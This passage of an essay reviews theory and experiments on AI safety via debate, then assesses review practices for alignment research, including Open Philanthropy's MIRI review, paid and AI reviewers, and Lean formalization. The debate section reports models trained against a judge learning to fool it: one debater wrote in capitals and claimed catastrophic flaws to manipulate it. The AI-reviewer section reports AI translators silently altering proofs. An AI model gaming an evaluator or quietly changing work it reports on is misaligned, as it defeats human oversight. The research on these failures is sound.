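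The derivation is well supported, because the team formalized the theorem in Lean. The formal version uses slightly different constants, and the team advises readers to trust those over the printed ones. The theorem may still not apply in practice, because the debaters have to predict human judgments very accurately. The theorem also doesn't cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions. Finally, Alice has to write her entire argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

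### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returned to debates that explore only a small part of a long argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

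Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with four claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 when the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that at least one of the four claims is false, because his probability for each claim can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.

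The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum average reward, provided she knows the right answer to every smaller claim and her argument is "stable".
- Whatever dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward below that minimum if she is wrong often enough. The reply needs only moderately more computation than her strategy, as long as she makes few claims per round. It works even if her argument isn't stable.

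So if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to whatever Alice does, Alice does best by answering correctly almost all the time.

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts cause only a small error in its conclusion. Errors of one percentage point in each of five claims can add up to five points if the conclusion requires all five to be true, but to at most 1.7 points if it requires only a majority. Each level of the argument multiplies the number of debates needed for a useful training signal by the same factor as the error. An argument with six levels therefore needs roughly 15,600 debates if every claim must be true, but only about 21 if a majority is enough.

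Many honest arguments aren't stable. In the prime-counting debate, a count is certain to be right only if both halves are right, so errors can double in every round. Over 40 rounds, this doubling leads to about a trillion debates, no better than testing every number. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano collected were also long chains in which a few errors could defeat the whole argument, so the theorem gives little assurance that an honest debater would win with them. Without stability, the protocol may fail to reward the truth, though it still doesn't reward lies.

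When a conclusion rests on what most of the evidence supports, the pieces of evidence also have to be independent, and the protocol doesn't check this. Five studies that all rely on the same faulty survey could support a false conclusion.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original main theorem, so this case also includes a derivation error. According to the acknowledgments, the Lean proof assistant rejected one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

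Nobody has proved that training will find Bob's good strategy. The proof constructs it by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers, which are not available in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on the full protocol, using questions about long texts for which they could check the answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about equilibria that training may never reach.

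### Debates in front of people and models

Debate has done best in experiments where the debaters can see something the judge can't. In the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Later experiments used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a judge who hasn't read the story but sees verified quotations from it, and who would score 50% by guessing. These experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

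*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review that debate beat consultancy when the story was hidden from the judge, although earlier experiments with short debates had found no benefit. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Some of the gain with hidden stories probably came from showing the judge the relevant passage, which is easier than helping it follow a difficult argument.

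Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. They scored the judges on a 100-point scale that penalizes always giving the same verdict:

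| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the experiments covered only five pairs of models. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the theorems, debate gets its power from going deeper over many rounds, which these experiments barely tested.

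Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

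This is modest evidence for debate. A coin flip would score 50%, and the debate group started lower, which left it more room to improve. With about 100 people in each experiment, the nine-point gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but in their own test the rise on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

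Their results with model judges were mixed. In one comparison, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Training against a judge

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but none of the debaters in these experiments on people and language models had been trained to win in front of their judge. An early attempt to train language models as debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report a significant improvement from such training.

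In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether debate makes the debaters themselves more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe training a model, Alice, to solve competition mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy peaked early and then fell. When a second model, Bob, criticized her solutions, her accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers. If those two figures were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach 69%.

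Bob also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Alice's accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of Bob's visible criticism, so the researchers had to add a limit. They don't mind if Bob lies, since they keep only Alice's first answer, but they acknowledge that a length limit could also cut off valid criticism.

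*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates training with less compute by generating several attempts and keeping the best. Ten attempts were enough to raise accuracy by 20% to 40% and, in some cases, to manipulate the judge.

### Why the argument could be repaired

In 2018 the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie was about as vague as the claim that the universal prior is malign. But it came with a theorem that assumed unlimited computation, and people could test that condition against real debaters. The malign prior argument has no such condition for a critic to test. When honest debaters got stuck in 2020, Barnes and Christiano could name the condition that had failed, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues could look for theorems that did not need it. The theorems they found cover only arguments that a debater can write out in full or that tolerate small errors.

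The most challenged assumption is now that the judge is reliable. The theorems treat the judge's answer to the last small claim as the truth, so Bob's capital letters could have no effect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges when the correct answer is known. It uses only debates in which the trick had already swayed a model judge, so it is better suited to showing that tricks can work than to measuring how often they would.

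Theorists have started to study unreliable judges. A 2026 analysis by Voudouris and others, cited by Carro and colleagues, shows that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win and suggests that diverse juries might reduce the risk. When Carro and colleagues tried juries, weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, their best result with human judges. No jury method significantly improved model judges' accuracy. In juries made up of copies of one model, a lone dissenter gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one.

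## Review practices that could raise confidence

Researchers who study idealized agents can get help finding flaws in their arguments from expert reviewers, forum readers, AI reviewers and proof assistants, which tend to catch different errors. Few of these practices have a long record in this field.

### An outside review of MIRI

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had moved into full-time research on idealized agents three years earlier. Open Philanthropy's staff found the work hard to evaluate, so they asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and organized an unusually thorough review. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei,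 also reviewed them, two to each paper. The outside reviewers helped judge how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers also considered whether the research would reduce the risks from AI, and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours on that question.

The reviewers mostly agreed that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the combined work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper, about a proof assistant that can reason about its own proofs, impressed its outside reviewer, and an unpublished draft by Kosoy divided opinion. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. Ten years later,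 deep-learning systems have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so deep learning looks likely to produce transformative AI within that 20-year period.

Open Philanthropy published the comments on three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). MIRI's director, Soares, answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Together they give a good idea of what expert review can catch.

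An outside reviewer found a derivation error in a paper on learning from delayed feedback. The proof of an important lemma bounds the probability that a total exceeds a fixed threshold, then applies the bound to a threshold that is itself random. For example, the chance that a die shows at least t is (7 − t)/6 for any fixed t from 1 to 6. But if t is set to whatever number comes up, the die is certain to show at least t, while the formula gives only one third when the roll is 5. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague of his posted clarifications.

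The same reviewer doubted that the main theorem supported the description on MIRI's website, which called the paper a step toward reasoners that notice patterns in the truth of mathematical statements. The theorem guarantees good predictions about a sequence only if one of the predictors the algorithm consults is already as good as possible. Soares defended the description but agreed that the assumptions were very strong. One of the advisers caught a clearer overstatement by Soares, who had written in a blog post that the axioms of probability force anyone to give a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement that logic could settle. This is true only of probabilities that respect every logical relationship between statements, and Soares accepted the correction.

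Nobody settled whether MIRI's research applied to real AI. The research concerned an obstacle that arises when a system tries to prove theorems about its own reasoning. An adviser expected real systems never to meet this obstacle, because they would use heuristics and turn to logic only where it helps. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to align AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

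Before the review, MIRI predicted that, whether or not its research was going well, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that prediction was right, their lack of enthusiasm is little evidence about the research. The gap in the proof is stronger evidence, because anyone who understood the lemma could confirm it.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) recommended a much larger grant, of $3.75 million over three years. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that MIRI had published little in journals and asked what criteria the funder had used. Open Philanthropy replied that its assessment was based largely on the reasoning of one expert reviewer. One competent person is enough to review a theorem, but it is risky to judge the value of a whole research program on one person's opinion.

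### Forum readers

Much of the theory of idealized agents first appears on forums such as LessWrong, where the most interested readers comment within hours or days. The new Alignment Journal, which covers this kind of research, calls such feedback "extremely uneven" because only the most popular work tends to get deep expert attention.

Even popular work can go unchecked for years. Readers refuted the resampling lemma in less than two months, but by Thornley's account they took more than a decade to correct the claim that coherence theorems imply capable agents will maximize expected utility. No one was responsible for comparing the coherence argument with the theorems it cited, though anyone could have done so.

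Forum readers have caught errors in derivation, interpretation and application. But a lack of objections under a post is weak evidence that its argument is sound, because no one can tell how many people checked it, if any.

### Paid reviewers

The organizers of ILIAD, an alignment conference that about 120 people attended in 2024, tried to combine the speed of a forum with the obligations of a journal. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that the first attempt produced nine papers and took more than eight months, although the organizers think two months should be the maximum. They had assigned each author two other papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

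The organizers of the next conference, ODYSSEY in 2025, offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies. The organizers couldn't tell how much of the promptness was due to the money and how much to the conference deadline.

They also paid one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a second abstract, which appears beside the authors' own. Daniel Alexander Herrmann wrote one for Abram Demski's paper on when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would choose to keep following it. Herrmann warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of the agent can recognize each other and coordinate. Another reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, covers a paper with a mathematical model of how general abilities emerge as AI models grow, and points out that nothing is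 learned in the model because it leaves out training.

Abstracts written by reviewers are a promising way to keep readers from misinterpreting papers. A reviewer of Conant and Ashby's paper, for example, could have warned that the theorem was much weaker than the title suggests. Readers who cite the paper for its title might at least have seen that warning. Nobody has yet tested whether these abstracts reduce misinterpretation. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw their paper, which could tempt reviewers to soften their criticism.

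The Alignment Journal grew out of these experiments and plans to pay reviewers more. Under one schedule it has considered, reviewers would get $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. They would also get $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer's abstract. An adequate review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review of the same paper would earn $1,500 if it arrived two weeks early and included the abstract.

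The journal's statement of scope covers theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It also includes counterexamples, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Gillen and Harwood's refutation would qualify. The malign prior argument would probably need a definition of "malign" and a specified decision to qualify.

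*The Alignment Journal* opened to general submissions on October 22, 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). That day its homepage listed no published papers and four under review, including Cifuentes's theorem on world models. Three of the nine reviewer places for those papers were filled. The journal therefore has no record yet of catching errors. Its senior editors include Kosoy and Hadfield-Menell, and its advisers include Christiano, Hutter, Irving and Krakovna. They know the field's arguments well, but many of them helped build those arguments, so reviewers from other fields will matter a great deal.

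### AI reviewers

In a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, an AI system wrote one review of each of the 22,977 submissions that went to full review. These reviews, which the organizers labeled as AI-written, contained no score or recommendation. According to the Alignment Journal's summary of a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and program committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2. The AI reviews did worse at separating major problems from minor ones, and they made more technical errors of their own.

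In the survey, 46.6% said the AI had caught concerns that humans would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed things that humans would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of a paper. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did.

To test the system further, the same team had an AI insert mistakes into 120 papers that the previous year's conference had accepted, producing 783 altered versions. The full reviewing system's detection rate was on average 21 percentage points higher than that of a language model given a single prompt. This test is better evidence than a survey, though an AI may more easily notice errors that another AI planted than errors that an expert made and overlooked.

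AI has also found errors that human reviewers missed in published mathematics papers, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed them. These cases don't show how often AI overlooks such errors.

Suppose an argument has a 90% chance of being free of derivation errors, and a reviewer would notice such an error half the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the argument is free of them rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 95%. A second, equally good reviewer who also finds nothing raises it to about 97% if the two miss errors independently, but adds nothing if they always miss the same ones. Ten reviews by copies of one AI model may therefore raise confidence little more than one review would, since the copies may miss the same errors.

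Survey respondents complained most often about the AI's weak judgment of a paper's novelty and significance. This matters for arguments about idealized agents, because deciding whether a theorem about patient reward maximizers applies to a language model is more like judging significance than checking algebra. AI reviewers may eventually do this well too, but the AAAI-26 results give no reason to rely on them for it yet.

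AI can also help human reviewers write better reports. At another AI conference, ICLR 2025, an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. People who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Xu have proposed that authors and reviewers argue in front of an AI that decides who is right, reversing the roles in AI safety via debate. The Alignment Journal thinks this would suit factual disputes better than disputes about a paper's importance. It plans a more cautious use of AI, in which reviewers see an AI's report only after submitting their own, so that the AI doesn't influence their first impression.

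### What a proof assistant leaves to people

A formal statement can be provable in Lean without being the one its author meant. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives an example. If an AI translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the type of number, Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers and drops the remainder when dividing, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1. Lean accepts a proof of this because it is true of whole-number division.

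A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition that affects its meaning, but can skip the proof if the only question is whether the statement is true. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that separates what a person must read from what they can skip. One theorem about Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results within its project, and a person needs to read only 14 of them. For one version of a theorem by Lennart Carleson, the number falls from 1,963 to 5. But in a project on digital signatures, the tool removed only 27% of the material on average, because so much of it was definitions. Theories of idealized agents may be more like the signature project, since they often need new definitions of concepts such as goals, power or catastrophe.

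AI systems still make many mistakes when they translate mathematical statements into Lean. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang et al., 2026) cites a benchmark of research-level mathematics on which the best system produced code that Lean accepted for 61.8% of the statements, but preserved the meaning of only 11.2%. On a different benchmark, Claude Code produced at least one translation with the right meaning in four attempts for 41.9% of the problems, and combining it with the paper's own system raised this to 79.8%. Somebody still has to identify the right translation, because Lean can't check whether its code means the same thing as the English statement.

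Another benchmark, cited by Jana and colleagues, supports Bastounis and colleagues' warning that AI may quietly change a written proof. On that benchmark, AI translators often corrected invalid steps without mentioning it. This is a problem for someone who wants to reuse the argument, though not for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. In other cases, formalization has exposed errors. Yanahama and Sannai mention that Joseph Tooby-Smith found one in a widely cited physics paper by working through it in Lean.

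Lean cannot catch application errors. A Lean proof of the off-switch theorem, for example, would not apply to a human who knows less than the robot. But Lean does require every assumption to appear in the code. If the code includes the assumption that the human has complete knowledge, someone who works with real systems can ask whether it is realistic.

### Structured proofs and searches for counterexamples

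In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a less laborious way to find gaps in a proof. The person writing the proof breaks it into numbered steps, then proves each step the same way until everything at the lowest level is obvious. Lamport recommends then going one level further. He developed the method after trying to explain to students a half-page proof from a well-known topology textbook. He had written five pages before he realized that the proof was wrong.

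The relevant part of the security proof for OCB2 might have looked like this:

1. Nobody uses the same mask in both ways.
    1. This is true when the sender encrypts a message.
    2. This is true when an attacker submits a ciphertext for decryption.
2. By step 1 and the theorem about XEX*, an attacker can't tell the component from a random one.

Step 1.2 is false, and an author who had to prove it would have had a good chance of noticing this 14 years earlier. But Lamport's method depends on the author remembering to list decryption as a separate case, which a proof assistant would have required. The evidence for the method is also mostly Lamport's own experience.

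Numbering the steps of a prose argument can also help two people find the step they disagree about, though it doesn't make that step easier to settle. For example, a reader of the malign prior argument might accept that short programs can simulate universes but reject the claim that their inhabitants would care about anyone else's predictions.

Searching for counterexamples by computer is often easier than writing a proof. Isabelle, the proof assistant in which Parsert and Kaliszyk formalized the utility theorem, has tools that look for small counterexamples before the user attempts a proof. Such a search would have caught Thorstad's mistake about power-seeking and impatient agents. His example has four states, so a program that gave each state a reward of 0 or 1 would have had only 16 cases to try. Finding the counterexample to the resampling lemma was harder because ordinary computer arithmetic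 made a real violation look like a rounding error.

Reviewers can also catch interpretation errors that Lean can't by testing a theorem's premises on examples that should meet them and examples that shouldn't. In Li's paper, an agent that prefers apples to oranges would have exposed the faulty continuity axiom, and an AI that strongly prefers catastrophe would have exposed the faulty safety condition.

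A failed search for counterexamples is reassuring only if it covered the cases where one might exist. Checking every agent with four states provides little evidence about an agent with a billion. No program can search for a counterexample to "advanced AI will probably seek power" until somebody defines the terms.

### Prizes for refutation

Cryptographers have used prizes to find out whether a scheme is as secure as it seems. Ralph Merkle, who invented one of the first public-key encryption schemes with Martin Hellman, offered $100 to anyone who could break its basic version. Adi Shamir did so in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a stronger version, which Ernest Brickell did in 1984. The sums were small, but by offering them Merkle showed skilled people that he wanted attacks and would acknowledge them.

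Prizes in AI alignment have more often rewarded solutions than refutations. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions. Wentworth and Lorell's bounty was for a proof, so they had closed it before Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the announced proof. If the bounty had also covered refutations, it would have stayed open for that work.

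An unclaimed prize for finding a flaw in an argument is evidence for the argument if the prize made people more likely to find one. In the malign prior example, critics had only a 10% chance of finding a fatal flaw if one existed, so their failure hardly raised confidence above 50%. If a prize had increased that chance to 50%, their failure would have raised confidence to 67%. A prize adds nothing if no expert notices it or if it is too small to justify a month of work.

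A prize for refuting a formal claim is easy to judge, since Lean or a working attack can settle who has won. A prize for refuting an informal argument needs a judge, and the person who made the argument is a poor choice. In the debate about the universal prior, the commenter who offered "maybe" $400 would have had to decide whether an explanation was convincing. The terms of a prize could instead specify in advance what would count as a refutation. Writing those terms would be useful even if nobody won, because the argument's defenders would have to say what would change their minds.

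### Costs and the shortage of reviewers

The financial cost of review ranges from almost nothing to thousands of dollars:

| Practice | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| AI review at AAAI-26 | Under $1 per paper |
| Report from a specialized AI review service | $30 to $50 per paper |
| Human review at ODYSSEY | $850 per paper |
| Human review planned by the Alignment Journal | $3,000 per paper |
| AI translation of a theorem and proof into Lean, using Jana and colleagues' system with Claude Code | $1.55 per attempt |

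The Alignment Journal estimates that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on review would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. Large formalizations can still take a lot of time or computation. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days and six billion tokens of AI output, according to Jana and colleagues, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment took people 19 months.

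Finding qualified reviewers is often harder than paying them. In a 2016 survey that the Alignment Journal cites, 75% of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to agree to review. Open Philanthropy could find only one outside reviewer for the paper on proof assistants. Conferences make the problem worse by assigning all their reviewers at once. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) switched to accepting submissions all year partly because its conference had matched reviewers to papers by availability and not necessarily expertise.

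Many government researchers, including most at the UK AI Security Institute, can't accept payment for reviewing, and neither can many foreign graduate students on education visas. The Alignment Journal is also concerned that payment could lead to disputes about quality and favoritism, and says it will change or abandon the scheme if it works badly. AI could ease the shortage of reviewers by checking algebra, searching for counterexamples and suggesting qualified reviewers, which would leave experts more time to consider what a theorem means and where it applies.

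### Would stricter review drive out early ideas?

In comments that Soares appended to his reply, Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly looks like "progress in conceptual clarity". His example is utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for designing an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses its off switch. The original version failed completely, but Yudkowsky still thought it was a big improvement on joking that it might be dangerous to hold the switch, because anyone who knew about the failure also knew there was a problem to solve. He expected the techniques that eventually work to have simple cores that most reviewers would find obvious. He thought complicated proofs were often a sign that researchers were still confused.

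He has a point about difficulty, since a reviewer who mainly rewards difficult mathematics would undervalue a simple proposal that makes a new problem clear. But his view also makes MIRI's work hard to criticize, because it can be used to explain away both weak results and reviewers' low opinions of them. Armstrong's proposal was useful partly because it was precise enough for Yudkowsky and a colleague to discover that it didn't work. That is close to the standard of the Alignment Journal, which asks for precision but not necessarily a proof.

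Researchers can also post a rough idea on a forum and submit it to a journal later. With labels like those Jaffe and Quinn wanted, readers would know which claims were still speculative. A more serious risk is that people who need publications will choose questions that reviewers know how to judge. In the discussion of the Alignment Journal's first announcement, a reader argued that most of the key questions about advanced AI are philosophical, but acknowledged that very speculative philosophy would be especially hard to review. If the journal rejects such work, that work will probably stay on forums, where an argument can circulate for a decade before anyone checks it.
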